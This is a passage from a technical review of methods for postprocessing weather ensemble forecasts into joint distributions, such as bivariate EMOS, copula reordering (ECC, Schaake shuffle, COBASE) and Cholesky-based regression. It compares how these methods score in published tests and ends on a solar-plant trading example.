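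Hydrologists adopted the Schaake shuffle early, because a river model needs realistic sequences of rain and temperature over a whole basin, and their observation records are often long. ECC suits weather services because it works at every grid point and adds almost no computation. By 2013, according to Schefzik and colleagues, weather centres in several countries were testing methods of this kind. At the UK Met Office, for example, Jonathan Flowerdew corrected rain forecasts so that the ensemble member with the most rain at a given place still had the most afterwards.

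The Met Office's open-source postprocessing system, IMPROVER, can fit EMOS, take percentiles from the corrected distributions and reorder them by the raw ensemble. When a service corrects each lead time separately, coefficients that change abruptly from one hour to the next would put jumps into every member. Schefzik and colleagues suggest constraining the coefficients to vary smoothly with lead time before applying ECC.

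## Joint distributions for unlike variables and for many places, 2015 onwards

A normal distribution suits both wind components, which share a unit. Temperature and wind speed have different units, and wind speed cannot be negative, so their joint distribution needs a different shape. For temperature at many places or lead times, a multivariate normal distribution is still reasonable, but it has so many correlations that forecasters must simplify them.

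### Temperature and wind speed together

Baran and Möller (2015), in *Bivariate ensemble model output statistics approach for joint forecasting of wind speed*, started from a bivariate normal distribution and cut it off where the wind speed falls below zero. Let **x**₁, …, **x**ₘ be the members, each a pair of wind speed and temperature, and let S be the 2 × 2 covariance matrix of the ensemble. The predictive distribution is

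**Y** ~ N₂⁰(**a** + B₁**x**₁ + … + Bₘ**x**ₘ, C + D·S·Dᵀ)

The superscript 0 marks the cut at zero. The vector **a** and the 2 × 2 matrices B₁, …, Bₘ, C and D are the coefficients. Each B lets the temperature forecast influence the corrected wind and the wind forecast influence the corrected temperature. The term D·S·Dᵀ is the matrix version of dS² in ordinary EMOS. The correlation therefore depends partly on the current ensemble, whereas the wind-vector EMOS of 2012 took its correlation from past forecast errors.

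Cutting off the negative winds changes the temperature forecast too. Let μ_W, σ_W, μ_T and σ_T be the means and standard deviations before the cut and ρ the correlation. With h = μ_W/σ_W, r = φ(h)/Φ(h) and k = hr + r², the formulas of Baran and Möller give

mean wind = μ_W + r·σ_W, mean temperature = μ_T + r·ρ·σ_T

correlation = ρ · √[(1 − k)/(1 − kρ²)]

Suppose μ_W is 2 m/s, σ_W is 1.5 m/s, σ_T is 2 °C and ρ is 0.4. Cutting off the negative wind speeds raises the mean temperature by 0.14 °C, because those cases were colder than average. The correlation falls from 0.40 to 0.35, because the cut narrows the range of wind speeds.

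One-variable EMOS usually minimises the CRPS, and the natural equivalent here would be the energy score. But the energy score of this distribution has no closed form. Baran and Möller used 10,000 random draws to approximate it when they evaluated a forecast. Doing the same during fitting, with about 3,350 training cases, would take more than 33 million draws for every trial set of coefficients. They minimised the logarithmic score instead, which needs only the density:

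LogS = log(2π) + ½ log det Σ + log Φ(μ_W/σ_W) + ½ (**y** − **μ**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**y** − **μ**)

Here **μ** and Σ are the location and covariance matrix before the cut.

With m groups of interchangeable members, the joint model has 4m + 10 coefficients. That is 14 for a single group and 42 for the eight distinct members of the University of Washington ensemble. Two separate EMOS models for that ensemble have 22 in total. The joint model has too many coefficients to fit from 40 days of data at one station, so Baran and Möller pooled the data from all stations.

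Their rival method was a form of BMA that they had proposed a year earlier. Baran and Möller (2014), in *Joint probabilistic forecasting of wind speed and temperature using Bayesian model averaging*, replaced the normal distribution around each bias-corrected member with a truncated bivariate one. The linear regression that BMA normally uses for the bias correction does not work after a cut at zero, because the location parameter is no longer the mean, so they estimated everything by maximum likelihood with an expectation-maximization algorithm for truncated data. (The formulas for the mean and covariance in the 2014 paper omit the shift in temperature, and those in the 2015 paper include it.)

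### Tests in the Pacific Northwest and Hungary

The Washington test covered 48-hour forecasts of maximum wind speed and minimum temperature at 90 stations in 2008, with 24,302 cases. The Hungarian test covered 42-hour forecasts for ten cities from May 2012 to March 2013, with 3,180 cases. The Gaussian copula method combined the marginal distributions from Independent EMOS using one correlation matrix estimated from earlier data.

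| | Washington: energy score | Washington: reliability index | Hungary: energy score | Hungary: reliability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 2.562 | 0.550 | 1.623 | 0.327 |
| Independent EMOS | 2.118 | 0.059 | 1.436 | 0.051 |
| Bivariate EMOS | 2.127 | 0.025 | 1.442 | 0.034 |
| Bivariate BMA | 2.110 | 0.015 | 1.434 | 0.031 |
| Gaussian copula | 2.088 | 0.021 | 1.384 | 0.075 |

Bivariate EMOS improved greatly on the raw ensemble, but its energy score was 0.4 per cent worse than that of Independent EMOS in both tests. The forecast errors of wind and temperature had a correlation of only about 0.18 in Washington and 0.13 in Hungary, where the observed values had a correlation of −0.03. Modelling correlations this weak should improve the energy score by about 0.1 per cent, and Bivariate EMOS could easily lose that much through its extra coefficients or through fitting by the logarithmic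 score. It had the better reliability index, though.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on the copula's lead. The copula forecast had the same margins as Independent EMOS, yet its energy score was 1.4 per cent lower in Washington and 3.6 per cent lower in Hungary. In Hungary its forecast ellipse was also about 7 per cent larger, measured by the fourth root of the determinant, although adding a correlation should make the ellipse slightly smaller. The two forecasts evidently differed in more than correlation, but the other differences cannot be identified from the published scores.

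BMA scored slightly better than bivariate EMOS throughout but took longer to compute. On a laptop, the median time to fit one day's coefficients for Washington was 74 minutes for BMA and 56 minutes for EMOS. A faster search algorithm cut the EMOS time to 19 minutes with almost the same results. For Hungary, the medians were 7.3 minutes for BMA and 2.2 minutes for EMOS, but the faster algorithm was unreliable there because it had to estimate 18 coefficients from 400 training cases. Baran and Möller considered all these times too long for operational use.

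The 2014 tests had already shown the effect of small samples. Giving each member its own bias correction produced a slightly better energy score than a shared correction with the large Washington sample (2.112 against 2.119), but a worse one with the small Hungarian sample (1.434 against 1.428).

### Bivariate EMOS with reordering

Bivariate EMOS covers two variables at one place. Schefzik (2015), in *Combining low-dimensional ensemble postprocessing with reordering methods*, joined several such forecasts by an adapted form of ensemble copula coupling (ECC), which normally rearranges corrected values one margin at a time. He forecast temperature and wind speed 24 hours ahead in Vienna, Bratislava and Budapest with ECMWF's 50-member ensemble:

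1. For each city, fit bivariate EMOS and draw 50 pairs of temperature and wind speed.
2. Reduce each raw member's pair to a single number and rank the 50 members by it.
3. Rank the 50 corrected pairs in the same way.
4. Give each member the corrected pair that has the same rank as its raw pair.

The pairs stay whole, so the relationship between temperature and wind in each city comes from EMOS. The ranks supply the relationship between cities.

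Schefzik tried ranking the pairs in three ways: by the 2008 pre-rank, by the average rank, and by the distance of the standardised pair from the origin, made negative if the standardised temperature was negative.

The test covered 3,983 days from 2003 to 2013, with a 50-day training window at each city. The table gives the average over 200 random samples for each corrected forecast. The reliability index is computed from the average-rank histogram, which is sensitive to missing dependence.

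| | Energy score | Variogram score | Reliability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.014 | 3.348 | 0.397 |
| One-variable EMOS with ECC | 0.773 | 2.467 | 0.052 |
| Bivariate EMOS, cities independent | 0.776 | 2.471 | 0.306 |
| Bivariate EMOS, reordered by pre-rank | 0.775 | 2.440 | 0.071 |
| Bivariate EMOS, reordered by average rank | 0.775 | 2.439 | 0.093 |
| Bivariate EMOS, reordered by signed distance | 0.775 | 2.437 | 0.076 |

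One-variable EMOS with ECC had a very slightly better energy score than any bivariate version. Schefzik points out that the spatial correlations among the three cities were much stronger than the correlation between temperature and wind within a city. ECC reorders temperature and wind separately, so it keeps each variable's full rank order across the cities. The bivariate method gives each temperature-wind pair only one rank. With the average rank, for example, a warm, calm pair and a cold, windy one can have the same rank, and the method may then match one in Vienna with the other in Budapest. The bivariate method therefore models the weak correlation between temperature and wind more carefully, but it reproduces the strong spatial correlations less exactly.

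This cannot be the whole explanation, because the variogram score, which is more sensitive to dependence, was about 1 per cent better for the reordered bivariate versions. The margins probably contributed to the gap in the energy score. Schefzik fitted the one-variable models by CRPS and the bivariate model by the logarithmic score, and estimated the bivariate model's 14 coefficients from 50 cases, although Baran and Möller had thought such local fitting impractical.

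He drew random values for all the methods to keep the comparison fair. In practice, one-variable EMOS can use evenly spaced quantiles, but there is no agreed equivalent for two dimensions. *COBASE* (2025) describes the inefficiency of random draws as a substantial problem that would affect any parametric joint method.

### One correlation function for a map

For temperature at 514 German stations, a joint normal distribution has 131,841 correlations. Feldmann, Scheuerer and Thorarinsdottir (2014), in *Spatial postprocessing of ensemble forecasts for temperature using nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression*, replaced them with a function of the distance d between two stations, which has only two parameters:

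correlation(d) = (1 − θ) · e^(−d/r) for d > 0

The range r determines how fast the correlation decays with distance, and θ is the share of the error variance that comes from variations too local for the station network to resolve. With θ = 0.1 and r = 100 km, for example, the errors at stations 50 km apart would have a correlation of 0.55.

Ordinary EMOS gives the means and standard deviations. The covariance matrix is **DPD**, where **D** is the diagonal matrix of standard deviations and **P** is the correlation matrix. This construction gives a valid covariance matrix for any set of places, including those without stations.

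To estimate θ and r, Feldmann and colleagues divided each past error by its forecast standard deviation. They computed half the average squared difference between the errors at each pair of stations, grouped the pairs by distance, and fitted the curve that the function implies. They repeated this daily with the most recent 25 days of data. Spatial BMA, an earlier method of the same kind, performed similarly to spatial EMOS but needs a separate correlation function for each ensemble member.

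The test used 21-hour forecasts from the German weather service's 20-member high-resolution ensemble between January and November 2011. Feldmann and colleagues included a locally adaptive EMOS, which predicts the departure from each station's recent average instead of the temperature itself. Its CRPS was 0.96 °C, against 1.04 for regional EMOS and 1.56 for the raw ensemble. The table shows the adaptive version with different assumptions about dependence. The energy score is for seven stations in Saarland, and the other columns are for the lowest temperature among 11 stations along the A3 motorway between Frankfurt and Cologne. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of frost and the outcome (1 for frost, 0 for none).

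| | Energy score, Saarland | CRPS, lowest A3 temperature | Brier score, frost on the A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 5.27 | 1.74 | 0.120 |
| Adaptive EMOS, independent | 3.28 | 0.96 | 0.103 |
| Adaptive EMOS, correlation function | 3.25 | 0.82 | 0.079 |
| Adaptive EMOS with ECC | 3.36 | 0.84 | 0.083 |

The correlation function improved the Saarland energy score by 1 per cent, but it improved the CRPS for the motorway by 15 per cent and the Brier score by 23 per cent. The expected minimum of 11 normal errors lies 1.59 standard deviations below the mean if the errors are independent, but 0.71 below if every pair has a correlation of 0.8. Forecasts that treat the errors as independent therefore make the coldest point on the road too cold, and salt spreaders would go out too often.

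ECC did nearly as well on the motorway. Its poor energy score in Saarland may be due to sample size, since Feldmann and colleagues scored 20 members for ECC and 10,000 draws for the EMOS distributions. ECC did far worse on the Dawid–Sebastiani score, with 1,665 against 14.2 for the correlation function. The 20 members sometimes varied together so closely that their covariance matrix was nearly impossible to invert.

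Independent forecasts exaggerated temperature differences between stations less than 50 km apart, ECC made them too small, and the correlation function came closest on average. But because one function had to cover all of Germany, its correlations were too weak over the North German Plain and too strong near the Alps and the lower mountain ranges. The function also changes only slowly, as the training window moves, whereas ECC's correlations can change with the day's weather.

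### Ten lead times and the Cholesky factor

Distance in time is not enough to model the correlations between lead times, because errors at 6 a.m. and noon may be related differently from errors at noon and 6 p.m., though both pairs are six hours apart. One could give each correlation its own regression, but the predicted correlations might contradict one another. Suppose three quantities have variance 1, and the regressions predict a correlation of 0.9 between X₁ and X₂, 0.9 between X₂ and X₃, and 0 between X₁ and X₃. The variance of X₁ − X₂ + X₃ would be 3 − 1.8 − 1.8 = −0.6, which is impossible. A covariance matrix is valid only if every such combination has a positive variance.

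Muschinski, Mayr and colleagues (2021), in *Cholesky-based multivariate Gaussian regression*, avoided the problem by predicting the Cholesky factor of the matrix. This is a matrix L with zeros above the diagonal and positive numbers on it, such that Σ = LLᵀ. For any combination with weights **z**, the variance is

**z**ᵀΣ**z** = **z**ᵀLLᵀ**z** = ‖Lᵀ**z**‖²

This is a squared length, so it cannot be negative. It is zero only if all the weights are zero, because the diagonal of L is positive. The regressions can therefore predict any numbers below the diagonal. They predict the logarithms of the diagonal entries, which keeps those entries positive. Muschinski and colleagues modelled the inverse of L instead, which has the same property and takes less computation.

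A modified version is easier to interpret. It predicts the error at each lead time from the errors at earlier ones:

yⱼ = μⱼ + φ₁ⱼ(y₁ − μ₁) + … + φⱼ₋₁,ⱼ(yⱼ₋₁ − μⱼ₋₁) + new error with variance ψⱼ

The φ's can take any value, and the ψ's only have to be positive. For example, if ψ₁ = 4, φ₁₂ = 0.8 and ψ₂ = 1.44, the variance at the second lead time is 0.64 × 4 + 1.44 = 4, and the correlation between the first and second lead times is 0.8. If the third lead time depends on the second in the same way and φ₁₃ is 0, the correlation between the first and third is 0.64.

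Muschinski and colleagues used 1,798 forecasts from an 11-member US ensemble to forecast the temperature at Innsbruck Airport for ten lead times, every six hours from 7.75 to 10 days ahead. The means depended on the ensemble means, the ψ's on the ensemble standard deviations, and all coefficients varied smoothly with the day of the year. The φ's depended only on the day of the year. The estimated correlations were generally higher in winter. In autumn they had a strong daily cycle, and early-morning errors had little influence on the following daytime.

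The Cholesky models beat a model with constant correlations on the Dawid–Sebastiani score, and the basic version did so in 75 per cent of months. They did not improve significantly on the variogram score. Muschinski and colleagues suggest that the variogram score may be more sensitive to means and variances than to correlations. The Dawid–Sebastiani score also favours models fitted by maximum likelihood, because it is in effect the same criterion. Allowing the correlations to vary with the season therefore gave at most a modest benefit here.

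ECC did much worse on both scores. An ensemble of 11 members can barely produce an invertible covariance matrix for ten lead times, which alone could make ECC's Dawid–Sebastiani score very poor, but this problem does not affect the variogram score. Muschinski and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the ensemble's poor skill more than a week ahead.

### Nearly identical variables

A Cholesky factor can still cause problems when two variables are almost perfectly correlated. *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* (Yi and Seo, 2026) uses a small neural network to forecast temperature, wind speed, humidity, station pressure and sea level pressure at 96 Korean stations, up to 48 hours ahead. The network takes station observations as input, without any weather model, and outputs the mean and Cholesky factor of a five-variable normal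 distribution.

Such networks usually keep the diagonal of the factor above a small lower bound for numerical stability. If two standardised variables have a correlation of 0.995, the correct second diagonal entry is √(1 − 0.995²), or 0.10. A bound above that value makes the predicted variance of their difference too large. Sea level pressure is calculated from station pressure, so the two have a similarly high correlation. With a bound of 0.05, the predicted variance of their difference one hour ahead was 10.5 times the mean squared error of the predicted difference.

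Yi and Seo then had the network predict station pressure and the difference between the two pressures, with the same bound. The ratio fell to between 1.0 and 1.3 across all lead times, and the CRPS of the difference improved by 40 to 67 per cent.

Replacing the network's correlations with zeros worsened the logarithmic score by 2.3 to 4.6 per forecast, but worsened the energy score by less than 1 per cent. The correlations did not improve forecasts of the chance of weather that is both hot and dry, which occurred in about 0.5 per cent of cases. For 6 to 48 hours ahead, these forecasts were slightly better without the correlations.

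### Where the number of parameters becomes too large

A normal distribution with L margins has L means and L(L + 1)/2 variances and covariances, or L(L + 3)/2 parameters in total. Muschinski and colleagues reduced this number by letting each lead time depend directly only on the five before it and setting the other φ's to zero. The number of parameters then grows linearly with L.

| Margins | All parameters | Direct dependence on five earlier margins only |
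|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 65 | 55 |
| 100 | 5,150 | 685 |
| 514 | 132,869 | 3,583 |

Each of these parameters has its own regression. The 65 parameters at Innsbruck required more than 500 coefficients, and one fit took about 1 to 2.5 hours. At the same rate, 100 margins would require about 40,000 coefficients. Muschinski and colleagues say that the full model becomes computationally demanding long before that, and that even the five-step restriction is not enough for very large L. They suggest describing the φ's and ψ's by a few smooth curves instead of estimating each one.

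*Scalable Fitting Methods for Multivariate Gaussian Additive Models with Covariate-dependent Covariance Matrices* (Gioia, Fasiolo and colleagues, 2025) presents more efficient algorithms for the modified Cholesky version and for an alternative based on the matrix logarithm. These make larger L feasible, but the number of entries in the full matrix still grows with the square of L. Restricting the dependence to a few earlier margins requires a natural order, which lead times have and stations on a map do not. For stations, the two-parameter function of distance remains the simpler choice, although it fits poorly in the mountains.

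## Testing the two-step methods against each other, 2020–2026

By 2017, forecasters who corrected each margin first and then restored the dependence could choose among the Gaussian copula approach and several versions each of ensemble copula coupling (ECC) and the Schaake shuffle. Each method's developers had mostly tested it against a few others on their own data.

### Simulated weather with known errors

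Lerch and colleagues compared the methods in 2020 on simulated data, where researchers can change the error in the mean, the spread or the correlations and keep the other errors fixed. Any change in the ranking of the methods must then come from the error they changed. In a real ensemble all three are wrong at once, and nobody knows the true distribution of the weather.

In the main experiment, Lerch and colleagues drew each observation from a normal distribution with five margins, such as temperature at five places in a row. The correlation was ρ₀ between neighbouring margins, ρ₀² between margins two places apart, and so on. They drew the ensemble from a similar distribution with its own bias, spread and correlation ρ, and tried 300 combinations of these values. For each combination, they generated 50 members per forecast, fitted EMOS on 500 cases, tested the forecasts on 1,000, and repeated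 everything 100 times.

A second experiment replaced the normal distribution with the censored extreme value distribution used for rain. In a third, the correlations changed over time. In one version, the correlation between neighbours could fall from 0.75 to 0.225 and rise back again, and the ensemble's correlations changed with it.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

Lerch and colleagues used the Diebold–Mariano test to decide whether two methods really differed, as did the later comparisons. The test value is

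T = √n · d̄ / σ̂

where d̄ is the average difference between two forecasts' scores over n cases and σ̂ is the estimated standard deviation of the differences. As before, values beyond about ±2 count as significant.

Ziel and Berk list the standard assumptions that the expected difference stays the same throughout the test period and that the covariance between two days' differences depends only on how far apart the days are. They call these assumptions very restrictive, though statisticians can relax them.

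Score differences on successive days are often correlated, and σ̂ has to account for this. Suppose a 100-day test gives an average difference of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the days are uncorrelated, T is 2.0. If the correlation is 0.5 between successive days and halves with each further day, the variance of the average is three times as large, T falls to 1.15, and the difference is no longer significant.

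A test can also miss a real difference. Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, measured this risk by statistical power, the probability that a score detects a forecast known to be wrong. For their one-sided test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, the power is approximately Φ(√n · d̄/σ̂ − 1.645), where n is the number of independent cases, d̄ is the average difference in score, σ̂ is the standard deviation of the differences and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the true average difference is a tenth of the standard deviation, 80 per cent power requires about 620 independent cases, or 20 months of daily forecasts. The paper tested five common scores on 19 kinds of forecast error and found that the scores generally failed to detect some basic errors. A short test that finds no significant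 difference is therefore weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

### When each method wins

The table compares the methods by energy score with ECC-Q, the version of ECC that uses evenly spaced quantiles. ECC-S uses stratified random values instead.

| Correlations in the ensemble | Schaake shuffle | ECC-S | Dual ECC | Gaussian copula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | same | same | worse if the ensemble is too wide | worse |
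| Too strong | better | better | better if the ensemble is too wide, worse if too narrow | better only if the error is large |
| Too weak | better | worse | better if the ensemble is too narrow, worse if too wide | better only if the error is large |
| Right, but changing over time | worse | same | same | worse |

The ensemble's bias hardly affected the ranking, because EMOS removes it before the second step. The true correlation did not affect the ranking either, as long as the ensemble reproduced it correctly.

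Dual ECC adds information about past forecast errors to the ensemble's rank order, and its results depend on two errors at once. If the ensemble is too narrow, EMOS pushes each member further from the mean. Dual ECC smooths these corrections across the margins, which strengthens the correlation. Take two margins whose ensemble has half the right spread and a correlation of 0.25, when the true correlation is 0.75. The adjusted template then has a correlation of about 0.60, which is much better. If the ensemble's correlation is 0.75 and the true one is 0.25, the template's correlation rises to 0.80, which is worse. If the ensemble is too wide, the smoothing weakens the correlation instead. (One passage in the 2020 paper gives these conditions the other way round, but its conclusions agree with this calculation.)

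The Gaussian copula performs worse because its random draws slightly degrade each margin. On the variogram score, it was about as good as the Schaake shuffle in the main experiment and never worse than ECC-Q.

The rain experiment gave broadly similar results. The Schaake shuffle did well whenever the ensemble's correlations were far off. In one scenario, where the observed rain had a much heavier tail than the ensemble, the corrected forecasts were often no better or only slightly better than the raw ones.

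Increasing the ensemble size from 5 to 100 members rarely changed the ranking of the methods. As the number of margins rose to 50, the Schaake shuffle's advantage grew and the Gaussian copula's energy score got worse.

Lerch and colleagues concluded that the Schaake shuffle is hard to beat unless the dependence changes over time, and they advise forecasters to try it and ECC-Q first. But their main experiment suits the Schaake shuffle unusually well. The simulated ensemble is independent of the observation, so it contains no information about the weather on a particular day. The best corrected forecast is then the long-run distribution, and forecast errors have the same dependence as past observations. In real forecasts, these two dependence structures can differ greatly.

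### Ten years of global forecasts

Lakatos, Lerch and colleagues (2022) checked these findings on real data in *Comparison of multivariate post-processing methods using global ECMWF ensemble forecasts*. They used daily ECMWF forecasts from January 2002 to March 2014, with 52 members (50 perturbed runs, a control run and a high-resolution run). Each joint forecast covered one variable at one station for the next ten days, so it had ten margins with dependence between lead times.

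They fitted EMOS separately at each station, with training periods of 720 days for temperature, 365 for wind speed and 1,816 for rain. They then compared four versions of ECC and five of the Schaake shuffle, including the similarity-based and minimum-divergence shuffles. The minimum-divergence shuffle required too much computation to run for rain.

| | Stations | Test period starts | Best energy score | Not significantly different from ECC-Q |
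|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 4,160 | 2004 | ECC-S | dual ECC |
| Wind speed | 4,388 | 2004 | ECC-S and the stratified Schaake shuffle | ordinary (quantile), similarity-based and minimum-divergence shuffles |
| 24-hour rain | 2,917 | 2007 | ECC-S | dual ECC, similarity-based and stratified shuffles |

Lakatos and colleagues describe the differences between the methods as generally minor. Dual ECC and the two newer shuffles never significantly outperformed ECC-Q. This is convincing because the test covered 3,732 days. If the days were independent, the test at a single station would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about a twentieth of the difference's day-to-day standard deviation.

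The methods differed somewhat more in their rank histograms. For temperature, the reliability index averaged 0.36 for both dual ECC and the similarity-based shuffle, 0.44 for ECC-Q and 0.45 for the raw ensemble. For wind speed, the ordinary Schaake shuffle had the flattest histograms, with an index of 0.64 compared with 1.03 for the raw ensemble.

The clearest failure was the ordinary Schaake shuffle for temperature. On the energy score it hardly improved on EMOS without reordering, and on the variogram score it was worse than the raw ensemble. It took its dates at random from the 720-day training period, so only about 23 per cent came from the same season as the forecast. Mixing seasons gave the first and tenth days almost the same rank order, although the forecast errors on those days are nearly unrelated. The minimum-divergence shuffle drew 43 per cent of its dates from the right season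 and did much better. The original shuffle, which takes its dates from the same season as the forecast, would largely avoid the problem.

In both the simulations and the real data, no method was best everywhere, random draws were worse than evenly spaced or stratified ones, and the Schaake shuffle failed when dependence varied with the season. The best method to start with was the Schaake shuffle in the simulation with fixed dependence, but ECC-Q with real forecasts.

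### The "independent" forecasts were probably not independent

Both studies included a baseline, EMOS-Q, meant to represent correcting each margin separately, with no dependence between them. It combines evenly spaced quantiles of each margin into members. Unless the quantiles are shuffled first, member 1 gets the lowest value in every margin and member 50 the highest, which makes the margins perfectly dependent instead of independent.

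The results suggest that this happened. In the simulations, EMOS-Q sometimes beat ECC-Q when the true correlation was strong and the ensemble's was weak. A perfectly correlated forecast can do this, but an uncorrelated one should not if the ensemble's correlation has the right sign. In the global comparison, the baseline's histograms of average ranks were hump-shaped, which indicates too much correlation. Missing correlation would have made them U-shaped.

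In these studies, the claim that two-step methods clearly outperform separate correction therefore rests partly on a faulty baseline. Two-step methods probably outperform perfect dependence, which is easier than outperforming separate correction. Earlier tests, such as those of Schefzik and colleagues, avoided this problem by drawing separate random values for each margin.

### COBASE

*COBASE* keeps the copula of the Gaussian copula approach and replaces the random draws:

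1. Fit a copula to past PIT values.
2. Draw as many random vectors from the copula as the forecast should have members, and keep only their ranks.
3. Take evenly spaced quantiles from each corrected distribution.
4. Put the quantiles in the order of those ranks.

Suppose the corrected temperature is normal with mean 14 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, and the four draws for temperature are 0.3, −1.1, 1.6 and −0.2. The ordinary approach turns these into 14.6, 11.8, 17.2 and 13.6 °C. COBASE uses only their ranks, 3, 1, 4 and 2, and gives the members 14.5, 12.3, 15.7 and 13.5 °C. The dependence still comes from the copula, but each margin has the same well-spaced values whatever the draws are.

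The test used 24-hour temperature forecasts for three groups of three stations from a 17-member Austrian ensemble, covering 2014 to 2018. It also used 24-hour forecasts of temperature and dew point, a measure of humidity, for six Dutch stations from ECMWF's 51-member ensemble, covering 2021 to 2024. EMOS and the copula both used the previous 30 days as training data.

| Energy score | One Austrian valley | Austrian peaks | Distant Austrian stations | Netherlands |
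|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 7.646 | 4.358 | 7.390 | 3.125 |
| Schaake shuffle | 2.601 | 2.232 | 1.962 | 2.763 |
| Similarity-based shuffle | 2.529 | 2.208 | 1.933 | 2.692 |
| ECC-Q | 2.658 | 2.213 | 1.951 | 2.699 |
| Gaussian copula | 2.618 | 2.257 | 1.986 | 2.708 |
| COBASE, Gaussian copula | 2.534 | 2.207 | 1.936 | 2.691 |

COBASE lowered the energy score of the Gaussian copula by 2.2 to 3.2 per cent in Austria and 0.6 per cent in the Netherlands. This is consistent with random draws causing the loss, because they do less harm as the number of members rises. COBASE recovers only part of the loss because its ranks still come from a random draw.

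COBASE's energy score was within 0.2 per cent of the similarity-based shuffle's. The shuffle had an advantage in this test because it could choose dates from about four years, including dates after the forecast. COBASE needed only 30 days, which makes it useful for a new ensemble without an archive of old forecasts. Replacing the Gaussian copula with three other types changed the energy score by about 1 per cent in the valley and about 0.1 per cent elsewhere. For temperature, then, how values were drawn mattered more than the type of copula.

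### Searching for a better rank order

The Schaake shuffle, ECC and COBASE take their template from somewhere else, such as past weather, a weather model or a fitted copula. In October 2026, Lakatos, the first author of the global comparison, proposed searching directly for the template that gives the best scores. The method, score-optimised copula coupling, works like this:

1. Start with a template made from 50 past observations.
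2. Pick a station and two members at random, and swap their ranks at that station.
3. Reorder all the training forecasts with the new template and compute the loss.
4. Keep the swap if the loss has fallen, and undo it otherwise.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until 50,000 swaps have been tried.

The loss for a template R combines the average energy score (ES) and variogram score (VS) over the training days, each divided by its value for the starting template R₀:

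Loss = α · ES(R)/ES(R₀) + (1 − α) · VS(R)/VS(R₀)

The weight α was between 0.25 and 0.75. With 129 stations and 50 members, there are 158,025 swaps from any template, so the search tries only a fraction of them and can stop at a template that is good but not the best. But it is fast, taking less than two seconds with 30 training days and about six minutes with the whole record.

One version finds a single template and uses it for every later forecast. A "warm-start" version tries another 50 or 100 swaps each day, using the latest 30 or 60 days of data. Some versions compute the training scores from corrected quantiles, and others use raw members. Some add a penalty for uneven rank histograms.

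Lakatos tested these versions on the same German wind speed and temperature forecasts used earlier to show the effects of separate correction. Most templates used training data from January to March 2016, and the test ran from 2 April to 31 December. Among the established methods, the minimum-divergence shuffle had the best energy and variogram scores for both variables. All six versions of the new method beat it, by 1.08 to 2.02 per cent on the energy score and 5.45 to 7.97 per cent on the variogram score.

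COBASE had the third-best energy score for wind speed among the established methods, but one of the worst variogram scores for temperature. It had to estimate the correlations between all 69 stations from 30 days of data, which gives each correlation a random error of up to about 0.18. This is much harder than estimating correlations between three stations, as in the Austrian test.

A third test covered both variables at 24 stations, using one template for the dependence between stations and between variables. The largest energy-score gains over the minimum-divergence shuffle were 3.98 per cent between stations and 1.16 per cent between variables. The gains over the best established method, which outperformed that shuffle here, were about 3.3 and 1.0 per cent.

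No method was best on every rank histogram. For wind speed, the minimum-divergence shuffle had the flattest histogram of average ranks, and the similarity-based shuffle had the flattest histogram of band depths. ECC with random draws did best on a histogram designed to check dependence. Adding the penalty to the loss made the first two histograms flatter but reduced the gains on the variogram score. On a version of the Dawid–Sebastiani score, none of the new templates was significantly better than the minimum-divergence shuffle for temperature, and the three fixed templates were significantly worse.

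### Were the settings chosen on the test data?

Lakatos chose the settings of the established methods by minimising the loss over the same nine months that she used for the final scores. For the minimum-divergence shuffle, she picked the best of 64 combinations of archive length, season and interval width. A forecaster could not tune settings this way in practice, and it makes the established methods look slightly better than they are.

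The new method's settings, including the weight α and the length of the training period, differ from one test to another. Lakatos does not state which data she used to choose them. If she used the same nine months, the reported gains are somewhat too large. The choice of settings probably does not explain all of the gain, because even the weakest of the six versions clearly beat the established methods on both scores.

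A more troubling result for the established methods came when Lakatos repeated the wind speed test with templates whose ranks were shuffled at random at each station, which makes the stations independent. The optimised template beat these random templates by 1.11 per cent on the energy score and 7.60 per cent on the variogram score. It beat the minimum-divergence shuffle by 7.82 per cent on the variogram score. The random templates were therefore slightly better than the best of the established methods on the variogram score, and about as good on the energy score.

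The EMOS-Q baseline in the same test had a variogram score 27 per cent worse than the minimum-divergence shuffle. It used the same corrected quantiles as the random templates, so if it had been independent it should have scored about the same as they did. This is the strongest evidence that EMOS-Q pairs sorted quantiles and is perfectly dependent. It also suggests a different explanation for Lakatos's comparison with the raw ensemble, where separate correction appeared to worsen the variogram score. The separate correction there was EMOS-Q, so the worse score probably came from too much dependence rather than lost dependence.

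It is unclear what the optimised template represents. Lakatos used one set of EMOS coefficients for all stations, which leaves errors specific to each station. If the observed difference between two stations is regularly larger than forecast, the search can improve the variogram score by giving the stations opposite ranks, even if their forecast errors are unrelated. Repeating the test with coefficients fitted separately for each station would show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

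### How large a gain matters

For temperature, the test statistic T for the energy score differences in this study was very high, between 10 and 20 over 274 days. If the daily differences were independent and normal, the new method would have scored better on about 73 to 89 per cent of days. The gain of 1 to 2 per cent is therefore almost certainly real for that period and those stations, but the test does not measure whether it is useful.

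Improving the marginal distributions can bring much larger gains. In Rasp and Lerch's German temperature test, fitting EMOS separately at each station lowered the CRPS by about 10 per cent. A forecaster who still uses one set of coefficients for a whole country should probably fit each station separately before refining the template.

For some decisions, though, the energy score understates the importance of dependence. Marcotte and colleagues describe the manager of several solar plants who must promise a day ahead how much electricity to sell. The manager earns the price of each unit promised and pays a penalty of λ times the price for each unit not delivered. The best promise is the 1/λ quantile of total production, so with a penalty of ten times the price it is the 10 per cent quantile.

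Suppose ten plants each have an expected output of 10 MWh, a standard deviation of 2 MWh and a correlation of 0.8 with every other plant. The table shows what the manager earns on average, at a price of 1 per MWh, with three forecasts of the correlation.

| Forecast correlation | Promise (MWh) | Chance of a shortfall | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (correct) | 76.8 | 10% | 68.2 |
| 0.7 | 78.1 | 11% | 68.1 |
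| 0 | 91.9 | 33% | 53.1 |

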